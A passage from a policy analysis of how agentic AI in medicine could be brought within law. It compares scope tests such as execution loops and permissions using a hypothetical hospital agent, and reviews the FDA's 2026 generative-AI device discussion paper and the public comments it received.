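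Osmond and Jego think the problem lies in how agents are defined. They examined eleven legal, policy and industry frameworks and found that many describe agents as if they reasoned like people, or treat autonomy as a matter of degree. In their view, a language model becomes an agent when a program runs it in a loop, carries out the actions specified in its output and feeds back the results. They want law to focus on that loop and on the instructions, tool permissions, access controls and sandboxing that the developer builds around it. Sandboxing isolates a program so that it can affect little else.

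Both papers treat tools and permissions as sources of risk, so they overlap more than their criticisms suggest. But the execution loop would be a poor basis for deciding which systems a law covers. All four versions of the hospital agent run in the same loop, so a rule based on it could not separate an agent that forwards a result from one that orders a scan. The rule would also leave out the script, even though it orders the same scan as version D.

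Osmond and Jego also overstate how reliably instructions constrain an agent. They write that an agent's behaviour is "strictly bounded by the system prompt" (the developer's standing instructions to the model) and by its permissions. But when Weissman and colleagues instructed GPT-4 not to direct clinicians, all of its answers in emergencies were still directive. An instruction only influences what a model is likely to do, while an access control can block an action that the model attempts.

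Nannini and colleagues are less troubled by the Act's general definition, but they agree with Gardhouse and colleagues that whether an agent falls within it is only the first step in working out its legal position. They argue that this position depends on the agent's field of use, the actions it takes and whose rights those actions affect. An agent that screens job applicants and one that summarises meetings may have the same architecture, but the first is high-risk and the second may have only transparency duties. They advise providers to start by listing all the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and affected people. They also conclude that a high-risk agent cannot currently meet the Act's requirements if its behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace.

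*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) compares the Act with rules for activities such as handling personal data, providing financial services and running online platforms. Such rules may not need to define an agent. For example, when the Dutch tax authority's scoring system wrongly marked benefit applicants as suspected fraudsters, the authority argued that it had not discriminated because no human had decided to. The Dutch data protection authority rejected that defence. A similar rule could make hospitals responsible for unsuitable scans, whether a doctor, a script or an agent ordered them.

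Rules about activities can become outdated too. The UK's Online Safety Act covers services through which users encounter content from other users. Its regulator, Ofcom, could therefore examine whether X had dealt with the risk of illegal AI-generated images spreading on its platform, but not the creation of such images by the standalone Grok service. Reed and colleagues also warn that organisations using agents often do not know about risks that arose earlier in the supply chain. For example, a hospital could be responsible for every scan without knowing why its agent uses one calculator rather than another.

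### Whether permissions are a fourth basis for scope

A law could base its scope on a system's permissions, as well as on method, influence and intended use. Permissions are part of a system's design, so an inspector can check them without watching doctors, and they also limit what the system can do. Nannini and colleagues mention an email assistant that needs permission to read messages but not to send or delete them. In a hospital, an agent's account might allow it to read orders, draft an order for a doctor to sign, or place an order itself.

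The table compares permissions with the other technical tests:

| Test | Versions A to C | Version D | Script that orders the same scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infers how to generate outputs (AI Act) | Covered | Covered | Doubtful |
| Computing power used in training | Depends on the language model | Depends on the language model | Not covered |
| Uses relationships learned from training data (HTI-1) | Covered | Covered | Covered if the calculator counts as part of it |
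| Runs a model in a loop with tools | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
| Has permission to place orders | Not covered | Covered | Covered |

Only the permissions test groups version D with the script, the two that act on the patient's care without a doctor. It also gives makers a better incentive than the other tests, because a maker that gives up the right to place orders has to leave that step to someone else.

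That step may still be a formality. If version D drafts orders and doctors sign them unread, the patient gets the same scans. An agent without ordering rights might also send its request to another agent that has them. A rule would have to cover such indirect routes and account for the risk of each permission, since the right to prescribe is more dangerous than the right to book a routine appointment.

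The hospital usually grants the permissions, so a maker may not know before sale whether its agent will be covered. Lawmakers could make the maker responsible for the permissions its product requests and the hospital responsible for those it grants. The hospital's systems could record each change in permissions, so that regulators could see when an agent's status changed. Reed and colleagues similarly argue that organisations should limit an agent's scope by technical means, because a policy of reviewing its decisions afterwards is not enough.

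Permissions are better understood as a precise influence test than as a fourth basis. The law would still depend on what the software can do to a decision, but the evidence would come from the software's design. Schuett's category of capability, described earlier, is the closest match. This approach works well for actions but hardly at all for advice. Versions B and C need the same permissions, because permission to send a doctor a message covers both a list of four options and a single recommendation.

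## What the FDA's 2026 consultation proposed and how people answered

In August 2026 the FDA asked the public how it should regulate medical devices that use generative AI, the technology behind language models and most agents. It suggested grading these devices by how independently they act and how much harm a wrong output could do, which is much like an influence test that also accounts for severity. But the FDA would grade only software that already counts as a medical device, so the consultation leaves open which agents the agency can oversee.

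### A request for comments

The discussion paper, published on 18 August, has 30 pages and 26 questions. The FDA calls it a way to get early input and does not address whether the agency would need new legal powers to carry out the ideas. The paper is good evidence of what the agency's device staff are considering, but weak evidence of what they will require.

Formal policy may be years away. According to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), many stakeholders had expected draft guidance rather than a discussion paper. For earlier kinds of AI device, the FDA issued a discussion paper in 2019, an action plan in 2021 and the main guidance only years later. In the meantime, its policy developed through decisions on individual products.

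### The two axes

The first axis grades what a software function does. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), a summary by a consultancy that helps companies through FDA review, lists four levels:

- non-directive information, such as a patient's risk of heart disease
- action-directing information, such as a push to seek emergency care
- action under a clinician's supervision
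- fully autonomous action.

The second axis grades harm, from limited to severe, that could result if someone relied on a wrong output. Suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy ranks low, while advice on adjusting insulin ranks high, although both only provide information. Among software that acts on its own, prescribing antibiotics for a confirmed strep infection ranks below starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

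The FDA treats directiveness as a matter of degree. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) explains that an output can become more directive as it becomes more specific or personal, even if it avoids words like "recommend". Adding "talk to your doctor" may not make it less directive. The FDA would also consider how a conversation is likely to develop, because a chatbot may start by explaining a disease and end by telling the patient what to do. A maker therefore could not get its product rated less directive just by wording the outputs carefully.

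The user matters too, because a patient may be less able than a doctor to notice a mistake, and a generalist less able than a specialist. The law firm Wilson Sonsini adds that a measurement can be risky even if it doesn't tell anyone what to do, because the user may have no way to check it. A doctor who receives "9 mm" from a nodule detector cannot tell from the number alone that the nodule is really 14 mm.

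The grid resembles the one in the FDA's 2019 draft guidance, which the agency dropped in 2022. The new grid rates the consequences of a wrong output instead of the seriousness of the patient's condition. For example, software that picks a moisturiser for a cancer patient deals with a serious condition, but a wrong choice can do little harm. The new grid also separates supervised from autonomous action, which is useful for agents.

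In *Regulating a Moving Target*, device regulation expert Lenz (2026) compares the axes to ISO 14971, a risk standard for medical devices that considers the probability and severity of harm. Lenz reasons that more independent software is more likely to cause harm because there is less oversight to catch its mistakes. But the probability of harm also depends on how often the software is wrong. Suppose version C of the hospital agent, which names one next step, is wrong for 10% of patients and doctors catch half of its errors. Then five patients in 100 get the wrong care. Version D, which orders the scan itself, ranks as riskier, but if it is wrong for 2% of patients and nobody checks, only two in 100 get the wrong care.

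This would be a serious flaw if the grid decided which products could be sold, but the FDA would use it to decide how much evidence a maker has to provide, and that evidence should reveal the error rate. The FDA can reasonably ask for more proof of a 2% error rate when no doctor will catch the errors.

### Placing the hospital agent

The FDA has not placed an agent like this one on the grid, but its examples suggest the following positions:

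| Version | Position on the activity axis | Reason | A harmful error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: forwards the result | Non-directive | It passes on a finding without advice | It forwards another patient's clear scan |
| B: lists options | Between non-directive and action-directing | The list is specific to the patient but leaves the choice open | It leaves out the biopsy the patient needs |
| C: names one step | Action-directing | It tells the doctor what to do next | It suggests waiting a year |
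| D: places the order | Supervised or autonomous action | The position depends on whether a doctor must approve the order | It never orders the scan |

All four errors could delay a cancer diagnosis, so the versions belong at about the same height on the second axis. They probably belong towards the severe end but below emergency stroke treatment, since a doctor may have weeks to notice the mistake. A maker could argue for a lower position by pointing to a milder error, such as an unnecessary CT. D's position on the first axis also depends on whether doctors really check its orders.

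The first axis is based on the assumption that more directive advice has more influence. The sepsis trial described earlier gives some reason to doubt this, because a list of treatments influenced doctors at least as much as a single recommendation did. B and C may therefore belong closer together than their labels suggest.

### Why an excluded agent never reaches the grid

The axes grade the risk of products that already count as devices. In a 2024 paper for its advisory committee, the FDA defined a "GenAI-enabled device" as a device under the statute that has generative AI as an integral part. Hall Render notes that the 2026 paper, too, is relevant only when a function meets the device definition. The FDA would therefore apply the four criteria and the other exclusions first, and use the axes only for the software that remained.

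Although the grid distinguishes all four versions of the hospital agent, the FDA might end up using it for only one. The exclusions probably cover versions A and B. If version C qualifies for enforcement discretion, its maker may never have to submit the evidence that the grid is meant to scale. Only version D is likely to face a review in which its position on the grid matters.

If the maker designed version B to send its list to patients, the agent would lose the CDS exclusion and probably reach the grid.

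Covington criticises the framework for leaving open whether a particular function is a device, which many developers need to know first. It also says the grid's relationship to the three existing risk classes for devices is unclear. Wilson Sonsini agrees that the grid does not establish whether a function is a device, but thinks it probably gives some insight into where the FDA might use enforcement discretion. That is plausible, since the agency used its 2019 grid for this purpose. The FDA could choose not to enforce its requirements for low-risk devices, but it could not use the grid to regulate an excluded agent, however risky. It would need a new interpretation of the criteria, the special procedure for withdrawing an exclusion, or a new law to do that.

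### Questions about agents

The FDA asks separately about agentic systems. According to Hall Render, some uses may fall outside its authority, including care coordination, clinical documentation, patient outreach and workflow support. An agent may be a device if it controls another medical device or takes clinically significant action. Ordering a CT for a suspicious nodule sounds clinically significant, so version D seems to be covered. But D's maker could call the same agent "workflow support", and the examples don't make clear which category would apply.

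The FDA suggests testing agents for some additional skills instead of proposing a separate framework for them. Innolitics lists these skills as planning within safe limits, recognising tool errors and stopping for a human check before irreversible actions. The tests address real weaknesses. In the experiment with faulty record systems, one model created duplicate orders when a confirmation went missing. Deciding which actions are irreversible is harder. A hospital can cancel an order for a CT scan, but it cannot undo the radiation dose once the scan has taken place.

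The FDA would assess the final product as its maker configures it, not the language model alone. This suits agents, because the same tools give very different results with different models. But hospitals that connect their own tools create configurations the maker never tested. An agent that works with three nodule detectors, four risk calculators and two language models has 24 possible combinations (3 × 4 × 2), and adding a fifth calculator makes 30.

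A maker can handle such changes with a predetermined change control plan, which describes them in advance so that they don't require a new submission. Hall Render points out that changes to generative AI may be difficult to specify beforehand. A plan could cover a named list of calculators, but not an unspecified program that a hospital later decides to connect.

Innolitics reports that in December 2025 the FDA cleared a product of this general kind from UpDoc, which uses agentic AI to follow up with patients between visits. A language model handles the conversation while a fixed protocol works inside it, under a clinician's supervision. That design is closer to the scripted workflow than to an agent that chooses its own next step, so the clearance provides little evidence of how the FDA would treat version D.

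### The models inside devices

Many device makers build on foundation models, which are general-purpose models usually developed by another company. The device makers may not know what data a model was trained on or when it will change. The FDA asks how they should detect such changes, and whether a voluntary "master file" would help. In this file, the model's developer would give the FDA confidential information, including the sources of the training data, the known ways the model fails, and commitments to announce updates. Device makers could then refer to the file, with the developer's permission, without seeing its contents.

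A master file would not authorise the model for any medical use, and the device maker would still have to prove that its own product was safe and effective. The EU's presumption of systemic risk is very different, since it depends on the computing power used to train a model. A developer would have little commercial reason to share its secrets, and the FDA asks what would make the files useful despite this. Developers might take part if device makers began to favour models with a file.

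### Should the FDA assess software like a clinician?

The most disputed idea is a competency-based approach to review, modelled loosely on how medicine trains and licenses doctors. No exam covers every patient a doctor will meet, and according to Digital Health Insights, the FDA similarly thinks it may be unreasonable to test a generative AI device on every possible input. The FDA cites several earlier academic proposals for such approaches, including a licensing framework by Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel.

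The assessment would have two parts. Benchmarking would test the device outside clinical care on up to ten elements: three for safety, four for clinical skill, two for performance under varied conditions and one for agents. Clinical confirmation would then test it under more realistic conditions, with options ranging from running it on past patients' data to a prospective study. "Shadow deployment", in which the device runs in a hospital but its outputs do not affect care, falls between the two.

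Shadow deployment would show what version C would have recommended, but not how doctors would have responded. Wilson Sonsini reports that the FDA recognises it may sometimes be right to assess the clinician and the software together. Assessing them together would produce the evidence an influence test needs, but too late to help decide whether a product is a device, because its maker would collect that evidence only after accepting that it was one.

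The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) objects to the word "competency". It wants the FDA to assess defined tasks, such as gathering information about a patient or recognising when to escalate, without implying that the software has general, human-like ability. The calculator benchmark described earlier partly supports this, since the best model did passably at the separate steps but got most of its final results wrong.

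However, the FDA would also tailor its tests to the device's intended use, so the two positions are closer than they appear from the argument over the word. Lenz thinks benchmarking and clinical confirmation are essentially verification and validation, which device makers already do, and doubts that new names will help. More fundamentally, Lenz points out that the FDA does not explain how makers should set the design requirements from which they derive a passing score. Setting those requirements may be harder than running the test if the agent's job is open-ended.

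Law360 reports that some legal experts fear the comparison with doctors could also cause confusion between regulators. State boards license doctors, so a federal assessment that looked like a licence might make it unclear which authority was responsible for an agent that did a doctor's work.

### Less proof before sale, more checking afterwards

The FDA also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale if the maker monitors it closely afterwards. Innolitics strongly favours this trade, arguing that a study before sale covers only one version of the software, while monitoring can catch failures that nobody predicted. Innolitics is not neutral, because its author proposed a similar trade at an FDA meeting in 2024 and the company sells testing and regulatory services to device makers.

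The argument is still strong for agents because their tools and permissions can differ between hospitals and change after installation. But monitoring finds some errors only after patients have been exposed to them. Lenz adds that the FDA may need new legal powers for parts of the plan and has in practice been reluctant to accept such trades. If the agent were excluded, Version B's maker would have no duty to monitor it, even if its errors became obvious in use.

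### What the comments asked for

The FDA received more than 500 comments, according to *GenAI*, a report from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. Comments show what people want and how they argue for it, but not how a rule would affect patients or products. The number on each side also does not measure public opinion, because people choose whether to write, and one letter may come from a single person or from a federation with thousands of members.

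The U.S. Chamber of Commerce represents businesses, including device makers, foundation model developers and health systems, many of which would benefit from predictable and lighter rules. The Chamber welcomed the two axes but found no consistent basis for placing products on them. It asked for objective criteria, with worked examples from different areas of medicine. It also wanted the FDA to consider whether a qualified person reviews an output before it affects care, and not to assume that software for patients is riskier than software for professionals.

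The Chamber warned that if small differences in classification led to very different burdens, "manufacturers may design around category boundaries rather than around actual risk". Critics of method tests predict the same thing, but this warning comes from an organisation whose members include the manufacturers. It also supports the Chamber's argument for requirements that increase gradually, and it is not evidence that anyone has redesigned a product.

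Two of the Chamber's requests are in tension. It asks for objective criteria, which create clear boundaries that makers can design around. The FDA could reduce this problem by asking for only slightly more evidence at each step along an axis. But the Chamber also wants the agency to determine first whether a function is a device under the statute, including its exclusions. That boundary is the sharpest, because a maker has no device duties for an excluded function. A maker therefore has much more to gain by moving its agent across that boundary than by moving it a little way along an axis.

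Provider groups wanted technology companies to be responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI medical devices, arguing that the makers are best equipped to evaluate them (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). The groups have an interest in this, since doctors and hospitals could otherwise have to answer for the software's mistakes. Their argument is convincing when one company builds and tests the whole product, but weaker when a hospital connects its own calculator to an agent. In a statement on generative AI in medicine, the American Medical Association, which represents doctors, called for "risk-based oversight" that also supports responsible innovation.

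Patients also commented, according to Reuter (2026) in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* Ruttenberg (2026), an autism advocate, raised a concern outside the main dispute in *The FDA Is Asking the Public How to Regulate AI Medical Devices*, criticising the consultation paper for not mentioning neurodivergent users. This is one person's view, but it matters for any influence test, because a product tested on typical users may affect other people differently.

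Device companies disagreed about how much they needed new guidance. In interviews with MedTech Dive before the deadline, UpDoc's chief executive, Sharif Vakili, praised the discussion paper and warned of a patchwork of regulation if the FDA did not lead. UpDoc already has a cleared product, so it has less to fear from federal review than a competitor without one. The chief executive of Aidoc, another medical AI company, said specific guidance would be helpful but not critical. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer at Honigman, said companies were waiting for the FDA to clarify its requirements because "no one really wants to be the guinea pig".

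In earlier consultations, AdvaMed, the device makers' trade association, wanted the FDA to focus on a product's intended use and its balance of benefit and risk, according to RAPS's *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach*. It also opposed new monitoring requirements that would duplicate existing ones, MedTech Dive reported. Those comments predate the discussion paper, so they do not establish what AdvaMed thinks of the two axes.

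Comments closed on 19 October. Two weeks later Reuter reported that the FDA planned to develop a policy on generative AI in medical devices, but the agency does not appear to have published a response to the comments. The January 2026 guidance on the four criteria remains its policy on which decision support software is a device.
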